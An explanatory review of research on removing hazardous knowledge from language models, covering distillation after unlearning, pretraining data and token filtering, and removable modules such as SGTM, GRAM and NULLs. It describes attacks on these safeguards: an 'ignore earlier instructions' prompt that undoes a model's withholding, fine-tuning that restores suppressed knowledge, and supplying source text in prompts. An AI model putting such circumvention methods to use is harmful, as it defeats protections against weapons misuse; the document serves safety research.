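A teacher that only suppresses knowledge may still reveal it through its output probabilities. The team gives the example of a company with data centres in two places, one of which the model should unlearn. Suppose the distillation text never mentions that location but contains a harmless sentence about the other. A teacher that retains both locations will give both a high probability at the end of the sentence, and the student will learn both.

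Applying unlearning to the teacher first should prevent this, but only if it lowers the probability everywhere it matters. In a preliminary experiment, the team made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into a small student, which was still vulnerable to relearning. Stories with trees resemble other stories much more than Korean text resembles English. Hazardous biology also overlaps heavily with ordinary biology, so the tree experiment may be the better guide to how distillation would work on it.

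*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) shows that a teacher's probabilities can carry facts about examples the student never sees. Behrens and Zdeborová had a small network memorise points with random labels from three classes, so that no pattern could reveal the label of an unseen point. They then trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the rest. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities scored about 50%, while those trained only on the correct labels scored about 30%, no better than guessing. They also tested a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that had memorised sums in modular arithmetic, and some students recovered every held-out answer.

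The leak depended on the *temperature* $\tau$ used to turn the teacher's raw scores $z_v$ into probabilities:

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so differences among unlikely answers have more influence on the student's training. This helps the student copy the teacher from less data, but it also passes on more of what the teacher memorised. Behrens and Zdeborová's teachers had not unlearned anything, so the results don't show how much supposedly removed knowledge an unlearned teacher would pass on.

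There is reason to expect some unlearned knowledge to pass to the student, because many of the unlearned checkpoints that Shone and Dunlap examined still ranked the correct answers first. Distilling such a model on text where those answers come up would train the student on probabilities that still favour them. Developers should therefore check how a teacher ranks full answers before distilling it.

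The same commenter argued that an RMU model roughly produces noise on text it detects as harmful and behaves normally otherwise. If so, distilling it resembles filtering the training text with a classifier, and anything the detector misses passes to the student. The team guessed that small changes in the model's behavior on harmless text also matter, but had not tested this. Shone and Dunlap found that some unlearning methods work by a trigger, which supports the commenter's argument.

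### Whether new weights are necessary

One of the paper's researchers draws a stronger conclusion in a later personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. The researcher argues that a network's weights support many abilities at once, so removing one ability means rebuilding much of what they share, and more rebuilding takes more compute. The researcher suspects that no method will ever remove a capability robustly with little compute. Damaging the weights enough is necessary but not sufficient, in the researcher's view, because a developer must still restore the useful abilities and test whether the unwanted one returns.

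The experiment with two students supports the essay's claim for training that adjusts only a model's outputs. It is weaker evidence about methods that choose which internal directions to change. CIR, one such method, uses far less compute than distillation and resisted a long attack fairly well. That test of CIR was too small to refute the essay, but it is a reason not to rule out methods that need less compute yet.

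The essay also cites research in which a student picked up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, but only when both started from the same weights. This is a reason to use a completely fresh student. UNDO's student starts from a damaged copy of its teacher, so it may be more likely to pick up traits this way, especially at low $\alpha$.

Newer methods distill into the original model instead of a fresh one. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses two auxiliary models to steer a model away from the material to be forgotten, then trains the original model to imitate the combined system on the forget set. This avoids running three models at once, but the student has already learned the material. The experiment with the oracle suggests that such a student would relearn it quickly, however well it imitates its teacher.

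*DUET* (2026) distills a student from a teacher model that has been instructed to withhold its knowledge of Harry Potter. When the researchers told both models to ignore earlier instructions, the teacher's score on the forgotten material rose from 4.52 to 37.62, close to the unprotected model's 40.59. The student's score rose only from 5.98 to 7.27. Distillation made the refusal much harder to override with a prompt, but the test involved no fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the knowledge was gone from the student's weights.

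## Keeping knowledge out or in removable parts during pretraining

Distillation needs a teacher that once learned the unwanted knowledge, and some of that knowledge can pass to the student. Developers can avoid this by keeping hazardous text out of the pretraining data, or by steering what the model learns from that text into a few weights during pretraining and deleting those weights afterward.

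### Filtering out documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered text related to biological threats out of a training set and then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. To build the filter, they had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The strong filter dropped the rest.

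The weak filter is less strict in the last stage of training, which uses higher-quality and more specialised text. At that stage, a small classifier checks the flagged documents and removes only those that look hazardous. This lowers the share of documents removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on other text in place of the removed documents.

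The filtered models scored at chance on WMDP biology when the test compared the full text of the answers. Their scores on tests of unrelated abilities didn't fall. Filtering lowered the score on multiple-choice questions less than Circuit Breakers did.

The differences became much larger under attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the WMDP biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. This attack requires the model's weights and a large collection of specialist papers. In their tests, filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles soon undid Circuit Breakers, with or without latent adversarial training, but didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

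Other WMDP experiments lack a reference model that was never trained on the hazardous knowledge, and a filtered model is a close substitute. Its slow relearning under attack shows roughly what to expect after real removal, and the models that regained their WMDP scores from a few dozen examples relearned much faster. The step counts aren't directly comparable, though, because O'Brien and colleagues used their own base model. They also stopped training once the unfiltered version reached about 50% on WMDP biology, so there was less knowledge to keep out than in a stronger model.

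An attack that directly altered the filtered models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but it did not have the same effect on scores based on the full text of the answers. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, about 0.06% of the tokens used in pretraining. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than compute. Making the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material would take more expertise. This argument is weaker for subjects where an attacker can simply download public papers.

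### When the prompt contains the information

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions from abstracts in the forget set. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. An attacker who can search the scientific literature, or who connects the model to a search tool, can therefore get around some of the filtering.

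Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model made it fail these questions even when the prompt contained the answer, because Circuit Breakers disrupts the model's activations whenever the subject comes up. The combination also resisted other attacks better than either method alone. But no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that explaining a laboratory technique requires precise knowledge found in only a few documents, while being rude or compliant does not.

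Some large developers already filter their pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They report a 33% relative drop in accuracy, measured against random guessing, on a test of harmful capabilities. If this means that the margin above guessing shrank by a third, the filtered model kept the other two thirds. The filter may have missed hazardous text, or the model may have worked out many of the answers from ordinary science.

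### Filtering single tokens

Filtering whole documents wastes harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Filtering can also miss a dangerous paragraph in a long, mostly harmless document.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, label individual tokens instead. If $m_i$ is 0 for an unwanted token and 1 for any other, the training loss on a document becomes

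$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_i m_i\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

The model still gets the unwanted tokens as context but is never trained to predict them. A stricter version, called removal, also replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder, so the token never appears in the model's input.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trying to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, while preserving biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens harmed biology knowledge less than filtering documents. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects. On open-ended health questions, a language model judged their answers correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

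The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These ratios exaggerate the difference in prediction because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 (an invented exponent), a 7,000-fold gap in compute would mean a loss about 56% higher, and a 30-fold gap a loss about 19% higher. The exam results and written answers are better evidence that the filtered models lacked useful medical knowledge.

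Rathi and Radford also report that filtering was ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method, and that the token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. The second finding answers a common worry about filtering, that a model must know a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it.

### One training step with a masked gradient

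A filtered model can't help anyone with the missing subject, including vaccine researchers, and any hazardous text the filter misses still trains the whole model. Shilov and colleagues address both problems with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, train that part on labelled text about it, and then set its weights to zero. The developer can keep the complete version for approved users.

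In their main experiment, a model with 254 million weights learned from English Wikipedia, and biology was the subject to remove. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads (the parts that pass information between words) and 64 of 4,096 neurons. The rest of the network was for everything else. The rules for each kind of text are as follows:

| Training text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
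|---|---|---|
| Labelled biology | Used and updated | Used but not updated |
| Labelled as another subject | Switched off | Used and updated |
| Unlabelled | Used and updated | Used and updated |

The treatment in the second row trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so that deleting them later does little harm. In the Wikipedia experiment, 10% of the articles on other subjects received this treatment, and the remaining 90% counted as unlabelled.

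An invented model with only two weights shows what the mask does. Let $r$ be the ordinary weight and $f$ the reserved one. On a biology document the model outputs $r+f$, the correct output is 1, and the loss is $\frac12(r+f-1)^2$. The gradient for each weight is then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial f}=r+f-1$$

Suppose $r=0.2$ and $f=0.1$. Both gradients are −0.7, so a learning rate of 0.5 increases each weight by 0.35. SGTM computes the same gradients but sets the one for $r$ to zero before updating the weights.

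| | $r$ | $f$ | Output | Output after deleting $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary step | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Masked step | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

After the ordinary step, deleting $f$ leaves some of what the model learned from the document in $r$, whereas after the masked step, deleting $f$ returns the output to exactly 0.20, as if the model had never been trained on the document. The model also learns less from a masked step because only one weight moves, so it needs more steps to learn the subject equally well.

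### Hazardous text without a label

If the same document has no label, the model takes the ordinary step and $r$ learns from it. This matters less once $f$ has learned the subject. Suppose repeated masked steps have raised $f$ to 0.8. The output is now 1, both gradients are zero, and an unlabelled biology document changes neither weight. Researchers call this *absorption*. In a real network, Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mainly updated the reserved weights, even though those updates were not masked.

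They measured how much knowledge still ends up outside the reserved weights by training a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter relying on the same labels would have let the model train on all 144 million tokens in the usual way. The leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but that range is far too narrow to predict what would happen in a large commercial model.

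In the Wikipedia experiments, the researchers fine-tuned several models on equal parts biology and other text. They counted the steps each model needed to predict biology text as well as a model trained on all the data.

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter that removed biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
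| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The RMU model relearned biology 6.5 times as fast as the model that never saw the biology articles, a clear sign that RMU had suppressed the knowledge. The SGTM model relearned it 0.93 times as fast as that model, but also predicted general text slightly less well than the filtered models. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match SGTM's general performance. In the later stages of this attack, the SGTM model relearned at about the same rate as the model with only biology filtered out. SGTM therefore appears only to match filtering here, though it still does far better than RMU.

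SGTM needed about 5% to 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

### Several removable modules in one model

SGTM reserves weights for one subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several. The method comes from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, and its name is GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. GRAM adds a small module for each subject next to the main block of neurons in every layer. The layer's output is

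$$h_{\text{out}}=E_1(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_{i=2}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the main block, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, a developer can choose among 16 combinations after a single training run. Filtering would take a separate run for each.

When GRAM trains on virology text, it uses both the main block and the virology module to predict the text, and it always updates the module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen during this step, but in the paper's experiments they also updated on a random 30% to 50% of these batches. In the two-weight example, that would mean taking the ordinary step up to half the time. On general text, GRAM updates the main block and sometimes also turns on and updates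 one randomly chosen module, so that the model works well with or without it. On unlabelled text, every part of the model is on and updates.

Letting the general weights learn from some hazardous text is a compromise. Roland and colleagues measured this compromise on a small model trained on children's stories, with four story topics as the removable subjects. They score a model by its *compute ratio*, the fraction of its training run that an ordinary model needed to predict the same text equally well. A score of 0.8 means the model does as well as the ordinary one did after 80% of its training.

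| How often removable topics update the general weights | General stories | Deleted topics | Deleted topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Freezing the general weights every time gives the best removal but lowers general performance. At the 30% setting that Roland and colleagues chose for their main comparison, GRAM scored 0.77 on deleted topics before fine-tuning and 0.86 after. Models trained separately without those topics scored 0.78 and 0.87. MaxEnt, the unlearning method Lee and colleagues used to prepare teachers for distillation, scored 0.84 and 0.98.

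Even the filtered models scored 0.78 because a model learns a great deal about one children's story from others. Neither filtering nor GRAM can remove what a model learns about a subject from the rest of its training data. Where GRAM scored below the filtered models, as it did when the general weights never updated, the most likely reason is that the whole model was weaker, since the filtered models were never trained on text about those topics.

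### GRAM on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

The more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights. It had a module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The model was trained on 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million tokens on each of the four subjects. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering the training data did. Both methods resisted fine-tuning about equally well, while fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

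This attack was weak, using about 500,000 tokens from each subject, repeated up to 200 times. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as many tokens. Roland and colleagues say their attack represents an attacker with limited resources, and that they expect a larger one to recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

They also trained models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion weights. Larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on the deleted subject and recovered less of the lost performance under attack. The smaller recovery is partly due to the experiment's design, because the attack stayed the same size while the training data grew. In a post on the work, Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms. This makes the results less reassuring for a developer worried about misuse, who cares mostly about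 how much the model can do in absolute terms.

A simpler method matched GRAM in most tests. The developer trains a model on filtered data, then teaches it each hazardous subject in a separate LoRA add-on, which only approved users receive. GRAM did better when several subjects were turned on at once, because the combined add-ons interfered with one another.

GRAM also had a large advantage when the researchers removed half of the labels. With every module deleted, its compute ratio on the hazardous subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and the add-ons, which had to treat the unlabelled text as general. Absorption probably explains this too. But the researchers removed labels at random, so the labelled half resembled the unlabelled half. A real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, and a module trained on typical documents may absorb those least. Roland and colleagues list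 this kind of labelling error as an open question.

For an open-weight release, the developer could delete the modules before publishing the model, so people who downloaded it would have no hidden module to switch back on. In a July 2026 statement of Anthropic's position on open-weight models, chief executive Dario Amodei pointed to this research as one promising way to make them safer, according to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

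### Removing one article out of six million

A module for each subject helps little with copyright or privacy requests, which might concern a single document. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia so that they could switch off what it learned from any one of the roughly six million articles.

In a design called NULLs, each layer has 500 always-on shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 *sink* neurons. A random number generator seeded with an article's title picks 100 sinks for that article, so the same title always gives the same 100. While the model trains on the article, those sinks are also on, and they and the shared neurons both update. The shared neurons can learn the article's facts too, and the method doesn't use labels for hazardous text.

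The separation comes from interference between articles. All six million articles change the shared neurons, but only about one in 80 changes a given sink. A fact that appears in just one article is therefore learned first in that article's sinks. Once the model can predict the fact, further training does little to store it in the shared neurons, and training on other articles gradually erases whatever was stored there. The shared neurons retain facts that appear in many articles because training keeps reinforcing them.

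To make the model forget an article, the researchers switched off that article's sinks and used those of the most similar article instead. The model lost facts that only the deleted article contained and kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article. NPO and gradient ascent damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. NULLs averaged 56.0% on four general tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

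For the relearning test, Ghosal and colleagues trained another model on web text plus the seven Harry Potter books, and a reference model on the web text alone. They then fine-tuned both on part of the books and measured how well they predicted the rest. With the Harry Potter sinks off, the first model relearned at nearly the same rate as the reference, while an ordinary model unlearned with NPO recovered within ten steps. Searching for prompts that would make the first model recite the books worked no better than the same search on the reference. This is unusually good evidence because the reference had not trained on the books before fine-tuning.

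However, switching the sinks off only suppresses the knowledge, because anyone with a full copy of the model could use the source's name to find the right sinks and turn them back on.

Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer can also set an article's sinks to zero permanently. This would stop an attacker from switching them on, but it would also damage other articles that share those sinks. Each article has 100 sinks chosen at random from a pool of 8,000, so each sink belongs to about 75,000 articles, and each deletion removes about 1.25% of every other article's remaining sinks. After 55 deletions, about half of the pool would be gone. A larger pool would slow this loss. The published tests switch sinks off and don't measure the damage from zeroing them.

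### Decisions that come before training

All of these methods require the developer to decide before training what she may want to remove. Filtering, SGTM and GRAM also require labels for at least some of the hazardous text. If a new kind of misuse is discovered a year after release, a model with modules for virology and cybersecurity has no module to delete for it. The developer would have to retrain, try distillation, which takes somewhat less compute, or use unlearning after training, which has mostly failed to remove knowledge.

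NULLs works without a list of dangerous subjects, but the boundaries between sources have to match what will later be removed. If a person asks a company to delete her address, and it appears in 40 articles about other things, the company has to either switch off all 40 articles or leave the address in. Ghosal and colleagues describe requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem. Hazardous knowledge is spread over so many sources that the shared neurons would learn much of it.

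Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities could be so closely tied to general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM can isolate them. Virology has a fairly distinct literature, but finding software flaws is much closer to ordinary programming. If a developer confined all the text relevant to finding flaws to a module and then deleted that module, the model might lose much of its ability to write code.

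The effect of later safety tuning is largely unknown. Roland and colleagues say that instruction tuning or training on human preferences could either strengthen or erode the separation between GRAM's modules and the rest of the model. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested NULLs after such training either, and O'Brien and colleagues left out instruction tuning. For a filtered model, or one whose modules the developer has already deleted, the main danger is that the model learns the hazardous facts from the tuning data. If the modules are still in place, tuning might also move some of their knowledge into the general weights, where deleting a module would no longer remove it.

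The models in these experiments are also small. The largest had 6.9 billion weights for document filtering, 5 billion for GRAM, 1.8 billion for token filtering, 1 billion for NULLs and 254 million for SGTM. Shilov and colleagues note that their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so they measured only how well the models predicted text. Roland and colleagues used the same kind of measure. This measure shows that a model predicts virology papers less well, but testing whether it could still help someone carry out dangerous work would require a much more capable model.
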